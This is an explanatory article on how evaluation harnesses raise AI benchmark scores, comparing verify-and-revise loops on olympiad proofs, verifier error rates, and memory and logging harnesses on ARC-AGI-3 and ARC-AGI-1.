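The systems in the Tier 4 comparison had different budgets. Epoch normally tests models in its own harness, which lets them run Python but limits tokens. Google's system used its own tools and had no limit on tokens or model calls, and its developers acknowledge that it probably cost more than the systems Epoch had tested before. Since Epoch's harness already provides Python, access to code alone cannot explain the 29-point gain. But no one has reported what Gemini 3.1 Pro would score with the same budget spent on repeated attempts and a vote, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the team structure and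 the reviews.

Both scores also come from the original problems, so they are not directly comparable with the 97.6% that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored on a corrected version of Tier 4.

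## How did checking and rewriting raise scores on olympiad proofs?

Voting and test runs cannot check an olympiad proof, so a harness needs a model to read it. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model look for mistakes in its own proof and then rewrite it. They report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each produced correct proofs for five of the six 2025 IMO problems this way. The baseline scores they cite for the three models are 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%, respectively.

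### Draft, check, rewrite

One model does all the work, in six steps:

1. It writes a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all, and for partial results rather than a guess if the model cannot finish.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. In a separate call, it checks the solution line by line and lists every problem it finds, without fixing any.
4. It reviews the list and deletes objections that are mistaken. This step is optional.
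5. It revises the solution in the light of the list, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes five checks, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

The list separates critical errors from justification gaps. A critical error breaks the argument. The prompt's example is claiming that A > B and C > D imply A − C > B − D, which fails for 5 > 4 and 3 > 1. A justification gap is a step that may be true but isn't sufficiently argued. The model skips any steps that depend on a critical error and checks the rest, while it treats a step with a gap as true and continues, so one report can cover several separate faults.

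Suppose the task is to prove that n²(n² − 1) is divisible by 12 for every whole number n. A first draft might go as follows. The expression is a multiple of (n − 1)n(n + 1), which is divisible by 6 because it is a product of three consecutive numbers. The expression is also even, so it is divisible by 2 × 6 = 12. The conclusion is true, but the last step is a critical error, because 6 is also even and divisible by 6 but is not divisible by 12.

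A revision could show divisibility by 4 instead. If n is even, n² is divisible by 4, and if n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even. One of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3, so the expression is divisible by 12. The next check might flag that the revision doesn't explain why divisibility by 3 and by 4 gives divisibility by 12. Most mathematicians would leave that out, since 3 and 4 have no common factor. The model can delete the objection in step 4 or add half a sentence in step 5.

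Huang and Yang turned off code, web search and all other tools, so every check relied on a model's judgment. Requiring a proof to pass five checks helps if the checking mistakes are independent. A checker that misses a particular error 30% of the time would then miss it all five times only 0.2% of the time. Correct proofs also fail more often under this rule. If each check has a 10% chance of raising a false objection, a correct proof passes all five only 59% of the time. But if the model cannot recognize why a step is wrong, five checks are little better than one.

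Huang and Yang say that, in their experience, the checker seldom misses critical errors, and running it again usually catches those it missed. They also found that it flags gaps no mathematician would mind. They did not measure either kind of mistake.

### The limit on thinking in one reply

Huang and Yang attribute the weakness of single attempts to the limit on how much a model can think in one reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro can think for at most 32,768 tokens, and proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. Its first drafts on IMO problems almost always reached the limit. Step 2 gives the model a new token budget to continue the same solution, and each revision gives it another. Grok-4 and GPT-5 don't have this exact setting, but Huang and Yang think they have similar limits.

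This would explain why writing many separate drafts helps less than repeatedly revising one, since each separate draft stops at the same limit. But the improvement could also come from the list of errors. Separating the two explanations would require giving a model the same extra thinking without the list, and Huang and Yang report no such test. They say only that solutions improved noticeably in step 2, before the first list.

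### What the baselines were

The baselines come from MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT that tests models on new contests soon after they take place. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, describe the method as best-of-32. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then judged them in pairs, in a knockout tournament, until one was left. Two people graded each winning proof independently, using a marking scheme that MathArena had written. Each score is an average over four runs, with seven points available per problem:

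| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total (of 42) | 16.0 | 13.3 | 5.0 |

The first two totals match the percentages that Huang and Yang cite. Grok 4's total of 5 out of 42 points is 11.9%, but they cite 21.4% from MathArena's website, which would be nine points. The two figures may come from different runs. Many of Grok 4's first replies were very short, often just an answer with no argument, so a prompt requiring full proofs could have raised its score without any checking.

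These scores already include the effect of a harness, best-of-32. After only a brief look at some of the proofs from before the tournament, one of MathArena's graders estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without it. If that is right, the tournament had already raised GPT-5's score about fourfold, and the total gain from a single reply to Huang and Yang's result is larger than the gain they report.

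### How firm is five out of six?

Five of six problems is 83.3%, but Huang and Yang write 85.7% and repeat it in their NeurIPS abstract. They do not show how they got that figure. They may have counted points, since 36 of 42 is 85.7%. Five complete proofs are worth 35 points, so the other point would have to be partial credit for Problem 6.

They name no outside grader for the IMO proofs. Their evidence is the proofs themselves, which they print in full, so any mathematician can check them. This is weaker evidence than a score from independent graders.

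The two sides of the comparison also count success differently. MathArena averaged points over four runs, while Huang and Yang ran their harness "some number of times" to obtain a correct solution. A model that fully solves a problem in one of four runs and gets no points in the others would earn a quarter of the points by MathArena's method and full credit by Huang and Yang's. Huang and Yang don't report how many runs they used or how many wrong proofs passed all five checks.

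In the first two versions of the paper, which covered only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Huang and Yang suggested that the model use mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. For the third version, they removed these hints and still obtained both proofs, but with more computation. The fourth version includes proofs that all three models produced without hints.

If all five of Gemini's proofs deserve full marks, Problems 1 and 2 account for 13 of the 21.7 points it gained over its best-of-32 score. Huang and Yang argue that the hints for these problems only reduced the computation needed to find the proofs. The most useful figure would then be how much computation the search takes without hints, but they do not report it.

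So it is unclear which method used more computing. Best-of-32 takes 32 drafts and 31 comparisons per problem, or 63 calls to the model. The other harness could finish a run in seven calls if the improved draft passed its first five checks, but revisions and failed runs could push the total far above 63. One pass through the six problems cost MathArena about $108 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $54 with GPT-5.

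The three models' identical results are weak evidence that the harness suits them equally well. Harnesses of quite different strength can get the same score on an exam with several moderately difficult problems and one that no system solves. In 2025, all three of Huang and Yang's versions solved five problems and failed on the sixth, as did systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* rates that year's easier problems between 5 and 25 on a scale of olympiad difficulty, below a problem rated 30 that Google's Deep Think had already solved.

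The goal in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of tiles that can cover a grid while leaving certain squares open. Gemini found a covering with 4,048 tiles and then tried to prove that no covering could use fewer. Its argument wrongly assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the open squares. A tile can be to the left of the open square in one row and to the right of it in another.

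### An outside test on a university contest

Better evidence comes from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students (IMC), which has ten proof problems on undergraduate topics. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Huang and Yang report that the model scored 94.5% with the code, which would have ranked third among 434 contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 92nd.

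This test avoids several weaknesses of the IMO result. The contest took place after the code was public, so Huang and Yang could not have adjusted the harness to its problems. MathArena's staff marked the proofs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report by the MathArena team, says that two experienced graders wrote a detailed marking scheme, took five problems each, and reviewed each other's decisions.

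The later report also describes the comparison system as best-of-32 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Huang and Yang call it "the base model alone". The 57.7% is therefore probably a tournament score too. If so, checking and rewriting added 36.8 points to a method that already used 32 drafts per problem, which is a stronger result than a gain over single replies. The result still covers only one model and ten problems, and the computing budgets may have differed.

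By 2026, the strongest models had little to gain from such a harness on school olympiads. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The best model available at the time of the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on it.

### NVIDIA's system at the 2026 olympiad

In 2026, official IMO graders marked NVIDIA's entry, a system of the same general kind, which Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. Like Huang and Yang's harness, it used no code, internet access or formal proof checker.

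Two of the three models in the system had extra training, so the 30 points do not count as a result achieved without retraining. All three are checkpoints, or saved versions, of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra. The first is the unchanged general release. NVIDIA fine-tuned the second on about 415,000 examples of writing, revising and checking proofs, and trained the third by reinforcement learning on 9,597 proof problems.

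For each problem, the system starts with 384 drafts, made by giving eight prompts to each of three checkpoints 16 times. The two retrained checkpoints then check every draft eight times each, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 verdicts are "completely correct". If no proof passes, the system has all three checkpoints revise up to 16 of the best-ranked proofs four times each, with the criticisms in the prompt. The cycle can run for up to eight rounds. If there are several finalists, the checkpoints mark each one 48 times on the olympiad's scale, and the system submits the one with the highest average.

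The four proofs that earned full marks were ready within 76 minutes of the start of their sessions. The whole competition run generated 2.31 billion tokens and took about 4,800 GPU-hours.

### What eight rounds did for the unchanged checkpoint

Moshkov and colleagues also tested frozen models by running each checkpoint alone on 30 olympiad-level problems, worth 210 points in total. In each run, the checkpoint wrote 128 drafts per problem, checked each draft up to 64 times and revised the best 32 in every later round. A jury of three models from other companies scored the results. The table counts points only for proofs the checkpoint itself had accepted, with the number of problems with an accepted proof in brackets. The last row adds the best remaining proof for each of the other problems.

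| After round | Unchanged | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 (5) | 47 (7) | 70 (10) | 91 (13) |
| 2 | 72 (12) | 82 (12) | 98 (14) | 160 (23) |
| 4 | 114 (18) | 137 (20) | 126 (18) | 167 (24) |
| 8 | 145 (23) | 152 (23) | 147 (21) | 167 (25) |
| 8, every problem scored | 162 | 180 | 165 | 188 |

The unchanged checkpoint's score rose from 34 to 145 points, but this overstates how much its proofs improved. After the first round, it had accepted proofs for only five problems, so the other 25 counted as zero, however good their best drafts were. A correct draft that failed one of its 64 checks would add nothing in round 1, then seven points once a version of it passed in a later round.

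Moshkov and colleagues report that the best first drafts from the checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning were worth 135 points across all 30 problems, in a separate experiment with more varied prompts. That checkpoint's final total was 180, so by this measure it gained about 45 points over the later rounds. Judging by the count of accepted proofs, the gain would be 105 points. They do not report a total for the unchanged checkpoint's best first drafts on all 30 problems.

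The choice of problems also makes a steep rise more likely. Moshkov and colleagues picked the 30 problems based on how the unchanged checkpoint had done in a preliminary run. For ten of them, it had first accepted a proof between rounds 3 and 8, and for another ten it had never accepted one. A checkpoint that starts low and climbs on this set is therefore partly repeating the results used to select the problems.

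Even so, this method can substantially raise a frozen model's score. After eight rounds, the frozen model was only three points behind the fine-tuned one, although the fine-tuned model had scored twice as many points in the first round. The loop made up for most of the missing training but required several more rounds of computing.

### More attempts, more rounds or a second checkpoint

If a harness has computing to spare, its builder can spend it on more first drafts, on revisions, or on drafts from another model. Moshkov and colleagues compared pools of first drafts by scoring the top-ranked proof for every problem:

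| First drafts per problem | Tokens (billions) | Points (of 210) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 by reinforcement-learning checkpoint | 0.76 | 135 |
| 256 by the same checkpoint | 1.59 | 139 |
| 128 by the same checkpoint, 64 by fine-tuned checkpoint | 1.55 | 159 |
| 128 by the same checkpoint, 128 by unchanged checkpoint | 1.06 | 140 |

Doubling the number of drafts from the reinforcement-learning checkpoint added four points. Adding 64 drafts from the fine-tuned checkpoint instead, which used about the same number of tokens, added 24 points, because each checkpoint solved some problems that the other didn't. When each wrote 128 drafts, they produced accepted proofs for 18 problems in total. Only the reinforcement-learning checkpoint solved seven of these, and only the fine-tuned one solved five others. Doubling the reinforcement-learning checkpoint's drafts recovered only one of those five. The benefit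 depends on which checkpoint is added, since adding the unchanged checkpoint's drafts produced no accepted proofs for new problems.

Revision also helped more than extra drafts, as far as the two can be compared. The reinforcement-learning checkpoint's revisions raised the number of problems with accepted proofs from 7 to 12 between the first and second rounds. In the other experiment, doubling the checkpoint's first drafts raised the number only from 13 to 14. The two experiments used different rules for accepting a proof, and the comparison is not at equal compute because the token counts leave out checking.

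Revision can turn drafts that look unpromising into accepted proofs. To save money, Moshkov and colleagues tried replacing the 64 checks per draft with three and revising only the top 32 drafts. For problems that the full system had solved in later rounds, they traced each accepted proof back to its first draft. In 44% of cases, the cheaper method would have discarded that draft.

More elaborate ways of revising proofs brought no overall gain. In one test, 51 problems had no accepted proof after the first round. Ordinary revision by the unchanged checkpoint produced accepted proofs for 44 of them after ten rounds, compared with 42 when the prompts also included lessons from other attempts at the same problem. In another test, on 47 problems, combining ideas from four different proofs succeeded on 22 after one round, the same number as revising one proof at a time.

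### How often the checkers were wrong

In a loop of this kind, a false accept ends the search, while a false reject leaves the proof in the pool, where the system can revise it or submit it at the end. Moshkov and colleagues measured both kinds of error on 300 proofs from their 30 problems, and counted a proof as right if the jury of outside models gave it 7 points:

| Checkpoints doing the checking | Clean verdicts needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
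|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both retrained (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both retrained | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both retrained | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The first row comes closest to testing Huang and Yang's method, in which an unchanged model repeatedly checks its own work. Almost a third of the wrong proofs passed all eight checks. The model probably catches some mistakes nearly every time and others almost never. If instead the checks were independent and all wrong proofs equally hard to catch, each check would have to pass a wrong proof 87% of the time to give this result. The observed pass rate does not apply directly to Gemini or GPT-5, because the models and prompts differ and the 300 proofs include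 unusually many difficult cases.

The panel that NVIDIA used at the IMO was far stricter. The percentages imply that 123 of the 300 proofs were right, and that the panel accepted 23 of those and two of the 177 wrong ones. Requiring only 14 clean verdicts out of 16 would have admitted 27 more right proofs and 28 more wrong ones.

Of the two wrong proofs the panel accepted, one lost a single point for a formality. The other earned no points because it assumed a symmetry that does not hold, and a counterexample refuted its answer. All three checkpoints had given both proofs eight perfect verdicts. Stricter voting among them could not have caught either mistake, so there is a limit to how many false accepts this panel can eliminate, and further checks by the same models would not raise it.

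Models also have trouble rejecting a proof when the statement itself is false. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, MathArena's staff had Gemini 3.1 Pro alter results from recent research papers to make them false, reviewed the altered statements, and asked models to prove them. A model gets full credit for recognising that the statement is false or admitting that it cannot prove it. With a loop of criticism and revision limited to three attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 34.8% and Step 3.5 Flash's from 7.1% to 27.8%. GLM 5.1's score rose only from 12.1% to 12.5%, although it used all three attempts every time. It apparently kept finding faults in its proofs, and it kept writing new proofs of the false statements.

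Models can be more reliable as graders when they have a marking scheme. For the 2026 USA olympiad, MathArena gave three models detailed schemes based on reference solutions, and people then reviewed every grade:

| Proofs written by | Score after human review | Gemini 3.1 Pro's grade | Claude Opus 4.6's grade | GPT-5.4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
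| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4's scores matched the reviewed scores almost exactly, while the other two models scored the weaker sets of proofs too high. This agreement may be inflated because the reviewers could read the models' explanations and, on two geometry problems, assumed that the models had together found every flaw. A harness at a live contest has no reference solutions, so verifying proofs there is harder than this grading was.

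The official marking of NVIDIA's entry provided a check on model graders that had no such help. At the deadline, both the system's own checkers and the separate jury of outside models estimated its score at about 32 points, two more than it received. The difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the official graders gave one point each. The jury's models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so the mistake was not limited to NVIDIA's checkpoints. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a shared blind spot.

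On both problems, the system had kept searching until the deadline, which suggests that no proof had passed all 16 checks. The error was therefore in assigning partial credit, which is less serious than accepting a worthless proof. NVIDIA let the search continue after the contest. After almost eight and a half hours on Problem 6, the system found a better proof. A panel of mathematicians gave it four of seven points without seeing the official marking scheme. The system did not improve its proof for Problem 3.

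## Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of actions, so the harness must prompt the model repeatedly for its next move. What information the model retains between prompts depends on the harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses with different kinds of memory. Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other.

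### What the model can remember

Astra reasons before it replies, and ARC Prize cannot see that reasoning. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning between requests. For long games it uses compaction. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that compaction means summarising a conversation that has grown too long and continuing from the summary.

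Suppose a game has a locked door, and the model has three theories about what opens it. Its earlier moves rule out two of them, so it replies with a move and a note that the lever probably opens the door. In the Standard harness, the next request includes the note but not the reasoning that ruled out the other two theories. If the lever fails, the model may waste moves retesting them. In the Provider Adapter, the model still has that reasoning.

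Astra took unusually precise notes, according to ARC Prize. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for three changes to two coloured mechanisms. But to write a useful note, the model has to predict what it will need later.

As far as ARC Prize has disclosed, neither harness lets the model run code, and the testing policy describes the two only in terms of memory.

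### The scores at equal effort

The two headline scores come from different settings. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at high effort. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at all six settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
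| X-high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points, close to the 37.2-point gap between the headline scores. The gap is much larger at lower settings, reaching 80.5 points at low effort. Each score comes from a single run, but gaps this large on 55 games are very unlikely to be due to chance.

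Reasoning effort made little difference in the Provider Adapter. The highest and lowest scores are 3.2 points apart, less than the value of two games. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. One possible reason is that a model needs less effort when it keeps its earlier reasoning than when it has to reconstruct it before each move.

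### Why more search does not explain the gap

On the grid puzzles, harnesses usually gained points by spending more on attempts and checks. But the Provider Adapter cost less than the Standard harness at every setting, by 34% at maximum effort and 60% at medium.

Total cost could be misleading because a model that fails to solve a level keeps playing until it reaches a limit, which adds to the cost. A fairer test uses only games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort setting. Across these 167 pairs of game and effort setting, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six settings, the 167 pairs are about a third of the total, and probably the easier third. They don't show how many tokens the harder games needed, but the lower total costs make it unlikely that Astra solved those games by searching much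 more.

The scoring also penalises blind trial and error, since a model that takes twice as many actions as a human scores only 25% on that level. For the leaderboard, *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's plan to stop a model at five times the human number of actions, when solving the level would earn only 4%. The designers also aimed to exclude levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

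Astra, running in the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

Together, the action counts and the lower token count suggest that Astra did better because it did not have to work out the same things repeatedly. Action counts alone could not rule out extra search, because a model can consider thousands of moves in its reasoning without taking them.

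### The same two settings with a weaker model

Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported semi-private scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Both models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it, and they sometimes beat a level without learning anything useful for the next. GPT-5.5 would describe the right idea and then move on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

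That analysis led OpenAI to look at how its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was playing. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost the record of its moves. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deletion. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI changed both settings together and gives no score for either one alone.

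Lost reasoning could explain some of the earlier failures, such as GPT-5.5's habit of reopening questions, but not all of them. Better memory would have preserved Opus 4.7's mistake in one game, where it solved the first level with a wrong theory of what a click did, then applied the theory more firmly on the second level and got stuck.

Much of Astra's 99.9% also depends on the model, since Astra scored much higher than Sol with either kind of memory. With the same two features, Sol scored only 38.3%, although that was on the public games and in OpenAI's own version of the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness on the semi-private games, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%.

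### PRO-LONG: a full record and the tools to search it

A third harness, PRO-LONG, gives the model a computer to work with. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it at Duke University on top of ordinary coding agents, which are models that can read files and run commands. After every action, the harness logs the level, the score, the model's plan, the action and the resulting board, and it never summarises or deletes any of the log.

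A log can run to 320,000 lines, far more than the model can read at once, so the model searches it with text commands or writes Python to analyse it, for example to find every action that changed the score. Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote a simulator of one game, replayed the logged actions through it, compared the predicted boards with the real ones, and corrected a rule it had got wrong.

An agent can search in a simulator without adding to its action count. In a game where the player moves two blocks through a maze, GPT-5.5 wrote code for the rules and ran a breadth-first search, which examines every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on. It found valid routes of more than 50 actions without making any trial moves in the game. With PRO-LONG, it scored 100% on this game in all five runs, while the same coding agent without the log averaged 34.2%.

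Fox and colleagues varied the tools to find out which parts mattered. These are GPT-5.5's average scores on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game:

| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

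The complete log helped little when the model could only read it, and the full set of tools helped much less without the log. Python made the largest difference, adding 11 points, while notes added little. When the harness erased the model's own files before every call, the score with the log stayed at about 41%, while the score without it fell by four points.

The log also made the model less dependent on the size of its context, the text it can process at one time. When the team reduced the context limit from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3% with the log, slightly higher than before but within the margin of error. Without the log, its score fell. PRO-LONG and the Provider Adapter address the same problem, but PRO-LONG stores the facts of the game outside the model, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's thinking about them.

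Adding the log to the coding agent raised scores by an average of 18.0 points across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. Opus 4.6 reached 42.4% with the log, compared with 0.50% on the official leaderboard. Most of that difference cannot come from the log, because the coding agent already scored far above the official result without it, and the two scores also come from different sets of games. Fable 5 averaged 94.6% when allowed 2,000 actions per game, at a cost of about $1,500.

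The paper's highest figure, 97.4%, uses the better of two runs for each game, except for games that Fox and colleagues ran only once. As with pass@k, scoring this way assumes that someone can tell which attempt was best. It can raise a score a great deal because results vary from run to run. GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.2% for an average run to 60.1% for the best of five.

PRO-LONG's instructions to the model are only about 30 lines long. WorldModeler, a rival harness, has a 600-line prompt with instructions to build and update a simulator. With GPT-5.5, it scored 45.1%, four points more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Detailed instructions about simulators therefore seem to have added little, perhaps because the model often wrote a simulator without them.

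ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against the board. ARC Prize gives no score for this test and describes PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. ARC Prize's human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

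### The claim of 99.95%

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even higher score than Fable 5's. Strands Agents is Amazon Web Services' open-source toolkit for building AI agents. Its developers adapted PRO-LONG's method for Claude Opus 5, giving the model a text log, search commands and Python. The model wrote 734 scripts and completed every level.

The announcement mentions 25 games, which matches the size of the public set but not the semi-private one. Strands Agents published its code, but the score is self-reported and the announcement mentions no verification by ARC Prize. It compares the result with Opus 5's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games and a harness without code execution. The 70-point difference therefore reflects changes in both the harness and the test set.

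The score is plausible, given how Fable 5 performed with PRO-LONG on the public games. But a near-perfect public score is weak evidence that a system can learn new games. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, as *ARC-AGI-3* explains. Nothing suggests that Strands did anything similar, but a harness builder can study the public games, and models released after the benchmark may have been trained on material about them. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of the models they tested may have had such training.

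Strands Agents also says that NVIDIA scored 100% with Opus 5 and a harness called AVO, and that AVO's code is not public. The same announcement gives Astra's score as 99.99%, but ARC Prize reports 99.9%.

An outside team can ask for a semi-private test, but ARC Prize selects only a few entries and doesn't verify scores on its community leaderboard by default. An entry must be open source and cost no more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize's policy sets the same limit for its own semi-private runs, although all 12 Astra runs cost more.

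### Which score is the model's?

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard. It argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can raise a score by building their own knowledge of the games into a harness, so the score would measure the designers' intelligence as well as the model's. It also had evidence that such gains did not carry over to other games. With a harness from Duke, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0.0% on another, BP35.

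Results from stronger models have since weakened the second argument. BP35 was also the most expensive game that Fox and colleagues singled out in Fable 5's run, at $298. In its better run, Fable 5 averaged 97.4% over 25 games. The points it missed add up to only 65% of one game, so it must have scored at least 35% on BP35. The gap between games may have reflected Opus 4.6's ability to use the tools as much as what the designers had put into them.

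The first argument does not apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategies or facts about the games. After OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer who uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface (API), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clear.

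ARC Prize now reports both scores. It defends the Standard harness as a common interface that gives every model the information needed to solve the games and lets each model decide what to write down. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, should succeed with it. The Standard harness also has a practical advantage, because the Provider Adapter leaves almost no room for later models to score higher. OpenAI already has a successor to Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *AI #197* calls the latest frontier model.

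OpenAI replies that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and retains that reasoning in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. On this view, the Standard harness puts Astra at a disadvantage that users of those products never encounter. A common interface can also affect models unequally if they were trained to rely on different kinds of memory. According to The Decoder, the dispute was also partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If so, the models were not tested on equal terms even before the Provider Adapter.

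OpenAI's argument is convincing about what customers can expect from Astra, and 98% to 99.9% is the better estimate of its performance for them on these games. But the higher score is not suitable for ranking Astra against models that ARC Prize tested only in the Standard harness. Constantin criticises the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which her own publication, The Next Web, had also printed. When both models are tested in the Standard harness, Astra still scores almost 55 points higher than Sol.

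ARC Prize defines the Provider Adapter as any company's own context-management features, so the policy could also allow Anthropic or Google to have theirs tested. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that the adapter is proprietary and closed to rival developers, and competitors indeed cannot use OpenAI's hidden reasoning state in their own models. ARC Prize's account of the adapter does not involve better prompts, although Live Science also reports warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation.

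In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, calls the model's symbolic descriptions of the games impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. Testing with either harness can't settle this because, as ARC Prize notes, every game has fixed rules and a definite goal. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI.

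## How much of a jump survives a controlled comparison?

Most of the jumps described so far come from comparing runs that differed in more than the harness. Moghe and Chin kept most other things constant. They ran DeepSeek V3.2 on the same 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks in four systems of increasing complexity, with the same grid format and scoring code. The score rose from 15.5% in the simplest system to 67.25% in the most complex.

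### Four systems built on one model

In the first system, the model reads the task and must return a grid without reasoning first. The second system is identical except that the model must write an analysis before the grid.

The third system, which Moghe and Chin call a pipeline, separates exploring from programming. Five runs of the model, called explorers, study the demonstration pairs independently. Each can use about 100,000 tokens and ends with a summary of about 4,000 tokens that proposes a rule and gives the model's confidence in it. Five more runs, called definers, each read all the summaries and write a Python function. The harness tests each function on the demonstration pairs. If a function passes at least half of them but not all, its definer receives the errors and can revise the function once.

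The fourth system, the orchestrator, lets a definer request more exploration when its program fails, up to three times. Each request starts two new explorers and mostly lists ideas that have already failed. On the falling task, for example, a definer could report that turning the grid over and moving every cell down one step are both wrong, so the new explorers would look for something else. A definer in this system can also keep revising for up to 15 steps.

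| System | Guesses per task | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid only | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| Analysis, then grid | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Pipeline | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Orchestrator | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

Running all 400 tasks cost less than a dollar with the first system and about $250 with the last. Each step up in score is too large to be due to the choice of tasks. The smallest, from the pipeline to the orchestrator, is 9.75 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.5 to 13.25. Moghe and Chin ran each system only once, but they estimate informally that repeated runs would differ by about two points.

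### What each part added

Several changes contribute to the 27.5-point gap between the second system and the pipeline. The pipeline gets two guesses, and with one it scored 54.75%, so the second guess added 2.75 points. Choosing among five programs added another 8.35 points over picking one of the five at random, which was right on 46.4% of tasks.

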